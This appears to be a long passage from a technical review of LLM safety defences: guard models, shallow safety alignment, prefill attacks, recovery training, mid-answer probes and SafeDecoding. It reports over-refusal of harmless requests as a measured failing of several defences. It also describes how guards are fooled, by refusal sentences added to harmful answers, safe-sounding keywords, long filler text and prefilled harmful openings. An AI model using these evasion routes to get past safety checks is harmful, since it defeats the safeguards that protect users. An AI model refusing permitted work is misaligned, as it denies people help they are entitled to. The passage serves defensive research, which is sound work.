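A developer can add text to a prompt instead of blocking or altering it. A self-reminder tells the model to answer responsibly, and a related method adds examples of harmful requests being refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists both methods, along with SmoothLLM, among defences that stop more attacks but also make the model refuse more harmless prompts.

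Cui and colleagues tried several defences on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Adding examples produced the most refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while SmoothLLM raised both only slightly. They also tested a system prompt that asked models to be helpful and safe. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and about 55% more of the harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%. A general reminder doesn't tell the model which requests are harmful, which probably explains why it often makes the model refuse more prompts that look suspicious.

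A reminder can help an attacker. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested one on LLaDA-8B, which fills in blanks throughout an answer. The reminder cut the success rate of one attack from 6.2% to 0.2% but raised that of another from 32.7% to 63.7%. The average over three attacks rose from 41.4% to 50.7%. The result may not carry over to ordinary models, which write from left to right.

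### Guard models and keyword bias

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers fine-tune it on labelled prompts and often on labelled answers. It computes a logit for each label and picks the label with the higher logit. Well-known examples are Meta's LlamaGuard3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Because a guard uses the whole text, it could in principle distinguish killing a computer process from killing a person.

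Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined how far guards depend on keywords instead. They scored each word w in the training data by its association with a label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

A word scores high for a label when the word is common and the label is more likely than usual in prompts that contain it. In WildGuard's data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark and words such as "What" and "How". The harmless examples were mostly questions, while the harmful ones were mostly commands, often beginning with "Write" or "Create".

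Tasawong and colleagues gave WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard meaningless lists of words, and both guards generally flagged more lists as the number of harm-associated words grew. Adding safety-associated words to 683 harmful prompts made the guards flag fewer of them. NemoGuard missed up to 135 of these prompts, while WildGuard missed 20.

The researchers then ran six guards on six test sets. The table shows WildGuard's results and the share of each kind of keyword in the harmless prompts. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

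| Data | Safe-associated words | Harm-associated words | Harmful prompts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 14.6% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
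| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

WildGuard was most precise on XSTest, whose harmless prompts have keywords most like those in the training data. Precision also depends on the share of harmful prompts in a set, so the rows are not fully comparable. But the scores imply that WildGuard wrongly flagged about 45 of the 100 harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and only about 3 of the 250 in XSTest, a difference too large for the share of harmful prompts alone to explain. WildGuardTest fits the pattern of higher precision with more similar keywords less well, perhaps because it comes from the same collection as the training data.

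WildGuard caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, which is evidence that it does more than count keywords. Like the harmless prompts in XSTest, these are mostly questions, and 36.2% of their words are safe-associated, compared with 9.6% in the harmful training prompts. A guard that only counted keywords would have let most of them through.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the influence of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords, and ran the guard on the result. They then subtracted part of that output from the original one:

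corrected logits = f(prompt) − α · λ · f(shuffled prompt).

Here α sets the strength of the correction and λ depends on how many keywords the prompt contains. At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised that share to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. Keywords had contributed to many correct labels as well as wrong ones, and removing their influence didn't enable the guard to recognise intent. Tasawong and colleagues therefore recommend more varied training data and training methods that reward attention to meaning.

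Better training may improve these guards. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents ARBITER, which reasons about a prompt before labelling it. ARBITER was trained on WildGuard's data and caught 96.15% of the jailbreak prompts in another collection, WildJailbreak. Many of the same researchers built both collections, so the test may be easier than it looks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a related guard that reasons in its hidden states. It raised fewer false alarms than ARBITER on XSTest-style questions such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?"

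Public test sets can make a guard look better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten guards from seven organisations. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts and suggests that the guards' training data may have included public test questions. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a small classifier that scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts. The zero may partly reflect a change of task, since the classifier's developers designed it to detect prompt injections, not plain harmful requests.

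### Refusal language as a sign of safety

Many guards also check the model's answers, where a different rigid heuristic appears, that refusal language means an answer is safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. In the training data for another guard, GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. Developers often get their safe examples from models that refuse and their harmful examples from models that don't, so refusal language almost always accompanies the safe label. But an answer can contain both a refusal and harmful instructions.

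Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to 282 harmful answers and changed nothing else. They tried three such sentences and counted a failure if any of them turned a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. To repair the guards, they looked for the components responsible by learning an on-off switch for each neuron and each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens). They learned the switches from 300 examples of the error, along with ordinary answers whose labels should stay the same. They then permanently turned off the components behind the error and left all other weights unchanged.

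| Guard | Failures before repair | Failures after repair | Components turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 2.85% | 8.6% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 11.70% | 2.7% |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | 18.09% | 0.35% | 1.6% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 6.38% | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 0.35% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 0.00% | 0.7% |

WildGuard caught only 67.38% of the harmful answers to begin with, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Unrelated sentences did so in 0.71% of cases. More complete refusals had a larger effect, while a fragment that expressed no refusal had none, so the guard was responding to more than isolated words.

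The larger versions of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard were much less vulnerable. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers had failure rates of about 5%, close to their rates with unrelated sentences. This supports the view that the training data causes the problem, although the guards also differ in other ways.

Across the seven guards that Feng and colleagues repaired, the average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary answers. The repair also worked on another dataset and with the refusal elsewhere in the answer. But the researchers used the same three sentences to find the components and to measure these failures, so the figures don't measure how well the repaired guards would withstand an adaptive attack.

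### Long and complex prompts

Most guards learn from short texts, and a harmful passage is easier to miss in a long one. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed labelled passages in Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations on inputs from about 250 to 32,000 words. The share of harmful inputs that the guards caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. WildGuard's share fell from 86.36% to 0.09%, partly because many of its outputs became unreadable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, falling from 83.73% to 68.91%.

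When Chen and colleagues filled the input with repeated copies of the harmful passage, the average share fell by only about 18 points, so length was not the main cause. Harmless text seems to dilute the evidence. In six guards they examined internally, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the logit for "unsafe" fell relative to the logit for "safe".

Chen and colleagues split long inputs into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the guard flagged any piece. Together with a rule that chose the piece size based on the input's length, this raised the average score of six guards across five tests by about 22 points. Splitting takes more computation and gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it will flag about 47% of harmless inputs that have 64 pieces.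 Two of the five tests contain only attacks, so they can't reveal false alarms. The other three count them, but the researchers had first removed any Wikipedia passage that a set of guards flagged, so the main test probably understates false alarms.

Jaiswal and colleagues compared keyword and pattern filtering with four other defences against long, elaborate jailbreak prompts. They tested six open models with 1 to 4 billion weights, using 74 prompts for each combination of model and defence. Filtering was the weakest defence overall. About 42% of attacks succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B with filtering, compared with about 39% when the same model had a safety instruction in its system prompt instead. In the best defence, a separate reasoning model checked each answer before the user saw it, and no attacks succeeded against two of the six models.

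Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that built-in refusal is more robust than external filtering, but their results don't quite support this, because their best defence was itself an external check. The results instead suggest that a filter works better when it can reason about a finished answer than when it searches a prompt for suspicious phrases. Checking answers this way requires a second model run for each one, which can double the waiting time.

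## Refusals that depend on the first words of the answer

Safety training mostly affects how a model begins its answer, whereas an external filter can check the answer at any point. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this limit of safety training "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Such a model has learned to open with a refusal, but once it has started to answer, it continues much as it would have before the training.

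### The forced-opening experiment

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with their base versions, which had no safety training. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

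To see what such phrases do on their own, the researchers started each base model's answer with one and let the model continue. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama 2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The best phrase made the base models nearly as safe as the chat versions, which, without a forced opening, gave harmful answers in 0% of cases for Llama 2 and 2.1% for Gemma. The base models had never learned to refuse, but in ordinary writing, people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. "I apologize" worked less well on its own, probably because people also apologise before helping.

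A few words are therefore enough to make a model look safe. That doesn't prove that safety training works this way, so Qi and colleagues also compared the chat and base models token by token.

### Where safety training changes a model

They measured the difference with KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P contains the chat model's probabilities for the next token and Q contains the base model's, then

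D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

summed over every token x that could come next. The result is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If the chat model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, it is only 0.02.

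Qi and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same harmful answers and computed the divergence at every token. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Training had made the models unlikely to start a harmful answer but had done little to stop them from continuing one already begun.

A standard safety test would miss this, because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

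p(answer) = p(opening) × p(rest, given the opening).

If training lowers the probability of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that opening, at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008. The model will then pass almost any test in which it generates its own opening. But in Qi and colleagues' experiments, safety fell sharply when the answer began with different words.

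The divergence curve is not conclusive on its own, because earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that fine-tuned and base models also grow more alike over the course of an answer in settings unrelated to safety. A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence that the model's safety depends largely on the first few tokens. When the researchers trained the Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations, a harmless task, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on changes to later tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

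### Why training rewards the shortcut

Supervised training data has no example answers that give half of a dangerous recipe and then refuse, so the model never learns what to do after a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores only answers the model produces. Once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what it would write next.

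The model also learns little from a refusal beyond its first words, because a base model can already predict much of what follows "I cannot". If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the training loss is −log p, and the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. The gradient is therefore 19 times as large for a surprising first word with p = 0.05 as for a predictable later word with p = 0.95.

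*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this for supervised training and for a form of preference training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It shows that both methods change mainly the early tokens if the base model is almost certain of every later token. Real models are less certain. Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and at 0.5 training still pushes on a token with half its maximum strength. The proof therefore explains why training favours the opening, but not why it would neglect the rest completely.

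A model can most easily learn to rely on the first words of a refusal when every refusal in its training data starts with the same phrase. Training data of this kind also led Kim and Kim's models to refuse harmless requests. SafeDecoding, a logit-level defence, uses the influence of an answer's first words by raising the probability of safe ones.

### Training on answers that start badly

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal came immediately after the request. Otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so that the model learned to stop partway and refuse. They also trained the model on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier answers, to keep it from becoming less useful.

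The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended. When an answer already contained 40 harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of a white-box attack that optimises the prompt fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The model lost little general ability. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

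An attack success rate of 18% or 19% is still high, and Qi and colleagues expected that adaptive attacks might do better. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma 2 model that had received this training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary Gemma 2 model. The training therefore helped well beyond the 100 tokens it covered, though far from completely. It was also easy to undo, since fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

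The position of the harmful text matters as well as its length. Lyu and colleagues gave a Llama 2 chat model the same kind of training and found an attack success rate of 9.0% when the harmful text came at the start of the answer, but 22.3% when it came later. Without this training, both rates were about 80%. Their own method checks 32 points in a refusal, finds the one where the model would most readily switch to harmful text, and trains the model to resume refusing from there. This cut the rate to 3.4% for harmful text that came later, while the rate for harmful text at the start was 11.0%. Each method did best on the kind of answer it had trained on, which suggests that the models learned to recover from particular situations more than to recognise harm wherever it appears.

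### Checking again later in the answer

Any-Depth Alignment repeats the choice between refusing and answering while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights. Chat software places a few special tokens between the user's message and the model's answer to mark the start of the model's turn. During safety training, this choice always comes right after these tokens. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that inserting them again in the middle of an answer might trigger the same choice, this time based also on the text written so far.

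In the simpler version, the software pauses the answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and sends the user the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues.

The other version inserts the markers, reads the model's hidden states at those tokens and stops the answer if a probe classifies them as harmful. In a small Llama model, the hidden states at the markers overlapped for harmful and harmless conversations at the start of the answer, then separated as it grew longer. At the last token the model had written, the two groups instead became harder to tell apart. Probes on the markers were more than 99.5% accurate across several families of models.

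The table gives results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The middle column shows how often each method stopped an answer that already contained 500 harmful tokens, as a range over four test sets.

| Check | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
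| Any-Depth Alignment, short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last column includes only the alarms that each check raised. The probe adds almost no over-refusal, but Gemma 2 refused 14.0% of the XSTest questions by itself, and a check that runs during the answer can't reverse those refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also ran four established jailbreak methods against Gemma 2. The probe cut the attacks' average success rate from over 50% to 2%. The attacks targeted the model and not the probe, so this was a static test. Later fine-tuning weakened the probe much less than it weakened recovery training. After 1,000 steps on harmless data, the probe still caught more than 99% of answers with 100 harmful tokens.

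A check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, while a separate guard model takes nearly half a second for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text may still reach the user before a check stops the answer. The method also offers no protection when users run an open-weight model themselves.

### An explicit decision in place of the opening phrase

A developer can also accept that the opening strongly influences the rest of the answer and replace it with a better one. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. Before each reply, the model writes one line assessing what the user really wants and another stating its decision to comply or refuse. It then writes a reply that should follow from the decision.

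The model learns this through reinforcement learning on the last turn of each conversation. The researchers built the training conversations from requests they already knew to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can set the reward without another model judging the answer. The reward is 1 if the decision matches the known label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion weights. XSB is another test of over-refusal.

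| Model | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies to human-written jailbreaks | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama, instructed to decide first | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama, trained to decide first | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, instructed to decide first | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
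| Qwen, trained to decide first | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. The reward may partly explain this, because it indicates which conversations came from harmful requests but not why they were harmful. The model can therefore earn it by learning what attacks usually look like. The researchers tried to prevent this by matching the harmless conversations to the harmful ones in form and length.

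They also repeated the forced-opening experiment, this time forcing a decision instead of a phrase. When the forced decision was to refuse, even the models without the new training gave only safe replies. When it was to comply, those models became much less safe, while the trained models stayed far safer. The training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

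The decision line seems to provide most of the protection. Without it, the Llama model handled human-written jailbreaks worse than the original model did, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less and mainly increased over-refusal. But the protection remains shallow by design, and it weakened when harmful text followed the decision, especially in Qwen. The test conversations were also fixed scripts, so no attacker could adapt to the model's replies, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

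### Whether the training method matters

If the shortcut comes from the way developers train refusal, other training methods might avoid it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with each of three methods: supervised training on written answers, the same training with reasoning before each answer, and preference training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Each cell gives the results for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, in that order.

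| Training | Attack success on StrongREJECT (%) | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless XSTest questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 / 72.1 / 33.3 | 55.5 / 59.1 / 51.2 | 6.0 / 0.4 / 17.2 |
| Written answers | 34.3 / 31.0 / 7.4 | 47.8 / 44.2 / 35.3 | 59.6 / 36.0 / 62.4 |
| Reasoning and answers | 6.7 / 7.9 / 4.3 | 45.3 / 38.6 / 36.6 | 42.8 / 0.8 / 24.0 |
| Chosen and rejected answers | 1.2 / 0.0 / 3.8 | 21.8 / 3.4 / 18.8 | 34.4 / 31.6 / 32.0 |

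Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that models learn more from reasons than from stock refusals. It also made the models much safer on StrongREJECT, which mixes direct requests with six simple kinds of jailbreak. It helped little or not at all on WildJailbreak, whose prompts are more elaborate. Preference training gave the lowest attack success rates in every case, but all three models then refused about a third of the harmless questions.

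Preference training used a different set of prompts because it needs pairs of answers, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Nguyen and colleagues also found that 7% of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

In Llama and Qwen, the difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually through the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers after training with the other methods. Refusal that is spread over many layers may be harder to disable. However, this spread is across the model's layers, not along the answer, so it doesn't show that the model would stop a harmful answer halfway through.

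Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method met all three of their goals, which were to spread refusal over many components, make the model safe without harming its other abilities, and let developers correct its behaviour with small edits. The first and third goals may conflict, because a small edit that can correct refusal might also remove it.

### Whether newer models still show the pattern

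Many newer models' refusals also depend on the first words of the answer. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found this weakness in the latest open-weight models and reports that larger size doesn't generally help. Zhang and colleagues found it in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Claude refused less than 25% of the time once an answer contained 100 harmful tokens, and inserting the markers again raised its refusal rate to over 95%. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so this result may not hold for closed models released in late 2026.

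Reasoning models can have this problem too, even though they have time to reconsider before they answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared small reasoning models from DeepSeek with ordinary chat models from the same families. While reading a harmful request, both kinds had hidden states that pointed partly towards refusal. At the first token of the answer, this signal dropped sharply in the reasoning models, which nearly always began with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refused.

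Yang and colleagues then forced the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety". On StrongREJECT, harmful answers fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based one. The 2024 experiment had found a similar effect. Longer phrases did not consistently work better. The signal had dropped far less in the Qwen-based model even though that model was less safe, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to a model's safety.

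The researchers also trained an artificial token to replace the safety word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The token cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 2.2% in the Llama-based model and 4.8% in the Qwen-based one. The jailbreaks in WildJailbreak still succeeded 23.2% and 24.9% of the time, respectively. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama-based model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen-based one.

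Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, asked how much the rest of the reasoning matters. They trained probes on only the hidden state at the first token of reasoning in four open reasoning models, including a version of gpt-oss with 20 billion weights. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, a probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word was almost no help in predicting refusal. The signal appeared as the model finished processing the request. These models therefore don't depend on a stock phrase as the 2024 models did, but whether they refuse is still settled very early.

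The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Some of the reasoning appeared to weigh whether to refuse, but 71% to 92% of its changes of direction had no significant effect on the final answer. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision is not a fault when a request is plainly harmful or harmless. But none of the four models gave fewer harmful answers and also over-refused less when reasoning was turned on, which agrees with Kim and Kumar's view that such reasoning often just approves a decision already made.

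Ri and colleagues also tested a defence that starts the model's reasoning with a short safety reminder. In Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminder made the model more cautious about both kinds of request but not much better at telling them apart.

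## SafeDecoding: changing the probabilities of the next word

A safety reminder or a forced opening affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A logit-level defence can raise the probability of a refusal only when something suggests that the model should refuse. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is an early worked example of this approach.

SafeDecoding first examines Vicuna's next-token probabilities during a successful jailbreak. "Sure" was far more probable than any other token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the top candidates. Because a refusal was still possible, a defence might only need to change the order of the candidates.

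### How SafeDecoding works

SafeDecoding uses a second copy of the model, called the expert, that is more likely to refuse. To train it, Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful requests in 18 categories and had the original model answer each one twice. They kept only the answers that GPT-4 classified as refusals, which left at most 72 training examples. They used the model's own refusals because other people's wording could change the expert's likely first words so much that they no longer matched the original model's. Fine-tuning the expert took less than a minute.

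For each new token, SafeDecoding runs both copies of the model, the original and the expert, and lists the k most likely tokens from each. It increases k until the lists share at least five tokens, and only those shared tokens remain candidates. Using the original model should keep the answer fluent and useful, while using the expert should ensure that the candidates include a way to refuse.

The software then gives each token x on the shortlist a new value,

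new(x) = p(x) + α × (q(x) − p(x)),

where p is the original model's probability and q is the expert's. With α = 1, the result would simply be the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which moves three times as far in the direction in which the expert differs from the original. Finally, the software normalises the values so that they add up to 1. The example below has only two tokens on the shortlist.

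| Token | Original | Expert | New value | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15 | 18% |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 + 3 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.70 | 82% |

Both copies rate "Sure" as more likely than "Sorry", but the combination makes "Sorry" much more likely. The expert therefore only has to be more likely to refuse than the original, even if it wouldn't resist the jailbreak by itself. When a request is harmless, the two copies should give similar probabilities, so the formula changes them little.

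The formula can also produce negative values, which cannot be probabilities. With α = 3, this happens whenever the expert gives a token less than two-thirds of its original probability. If the original model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and the expert gave it 0.30, the new value would be 0.60 + 3 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.30. Xu and colleagues say they normalise the values but don't explain how they treat negative ones.

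Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, suggest using the exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities. It can handle negative values, but it would also change the 18% and 82% in the example to about 37% and 63%. This change matters only if the software draws a token at random. In Xu and colleagues' main tests, the software always picked the token with the highest value, so the choice of formula would make no difference.

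SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens of an answer, and the original model writes the rest alone. Running the expert alongside the original model throughout would take more computation and make the answers too cautious. The expert refuses many harmless requests, so it scored only 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 6.70 for the original Vicuna and 6.63 for Vicuna with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding increased the average time per token by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2.

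With shallow safety alignment, a model that has begun to refuse usually goes on refusing, so changing the first two tokens can be enough to stop a jailbreak. SafeDecoding exploits this dependence on the opening but does not reduce it. In 31 of 250 answers, the model first refused and then complied.

### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models against six known jailbreak methods. The table gives the average attack success rate across the six methods and the rate for the most successful one.

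| Model | No defence, average | SafeDecoding, average | SafeDecoding, most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83.2% | 3.7% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | 10.3% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Guanaco | 84.5% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Falcon | 81.7% | 5.8% | 12% |
| Dolphin | 92.3% | 56.2% | 100% |

Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, trained to comply with almost anything. Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to refuse in order to get refusals for its expert's training data. Even with SafeDecoding, it answered 66% of the plain harmful requests from AdvBench. The method seems to need a model that already tends to refuse fairly often.

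These success rates come from keyword matching, a lenient test for a defence that works by putting stock refusal phrases at the start of an answer. GPT-4 also rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the two measures sometimes conflicted. One attack on Guanaco succeeded 2% of the time by keyword matching, yet the model's answers averaged 2.54 for harm. For Vicuna and Llama 2, the ratings stayed close to 1, so the improvement in those models was more than a change of wording.

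The original tests of helpfulness used ordinary tasks, which are a weak test of over-refusal. Wang and colleagues later ran SafeDecoding on the harmless XSTest questions with Llama 2. False refusals rose from 20.0% to 28.4% when a model judged the answers, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when they were counted by keyword matching. The large gap between the two measures suggests that many answers began like a refusal and then helped. SafeDecoding also lowered Vicuna's score on grade-school maths problems from 24.6% to 15.5%, but Llama 2 lost only about one point.

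### Forcing a single word

If the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses, a defence may not need an expert model. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, collected 72 refusals from each of several models and recorded the first word. It was "I" in about 87% of the refusals from Llama 2 and Vicuna, and in all of those from newer models such as Qwen2.5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Their defence draws the first word of every answer from this record, so nearly every answer starts with "I", and the model then writes the rest normally.

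Many refusals start with "I", but so do helpful answers, such as "I'd be happy to help". The model can still refuse or help after the first word, which probably explains why the method adds little over-refusal in most models. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 41.2% to 42.4% in Llama 2 and from 2.0% to 4.0% in Qwen2.5, but from 12.0% to 20.8% in Gemma 2. Forcing more of the refusal made a helpful answer harder to produce, and the quality of Llama 2's answers fell by about 1.5% with one forced token, 11% with two and 24% with four.

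The table compares this defence with SafeDecoding, using average success rates over eight known attacks.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Single trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 78.5% | 14.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 | 11.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 50.8% | 29.3% | 15.0% |

SafeDecoding did much worse here than in its original tests. One attack that Xu and colleagues had not tested succeeded against SafeDecoding 98% of the time on Vicuna. On Gemma 2, SafeDecoding was unusable because the model often ended its answer immediately.

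Gu and colleagues also used keyword matching, but had two people read 50 of the answers it had marked as harmless for each model. None of these answers turned harmful later on.

Forcing the first word is awkward when the answer must follow a strict format, as computer code must. Gu and colleagues removed the unwanted introduction before running each program, but Qwen2.5's score on a coding test still fell from 72.0% to 63.4%. They describe the loss on coding and maths as "extremely marginal", which fits the maths scores but not this 8.6-point drop.

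### Acting later in the answer

Wang and colleagues tried to extend SafeDecoding past the opening of an answer. As their expert, they used TinyLlama, a much smaller model with 1.1 billion weights, and trained it to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer. The training used the recovery examples from the work on shallow alignment. They didn't retrain the large model.

Using a small expert also saves time, through a technique called speculative sampling. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. In Wang and colleagues' version, the software checks the draft against a combination of both models' probabilities. It then computes the share of drafted tokens that it accepted in each block of b tokens:

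match ratio = accepted tokens / b.

With b = 7, six accepted tokens give a ratio of 0.86 and two give 0.29. A low ratio means the models' predictions differ, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of a jailbreak. While the ratio is high, the software chooses mainly from tokens that both models rank highly. When it drops, the software also includes tokens that only one of them ranks highly, so a refusal can become a candidate even if the large model gives it a very low probability.

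To test this, the researchers measured how often a model went on to give a harmful answer after one had already begun.

| Model | Harmful tokens already present | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative safety-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 33.0% | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
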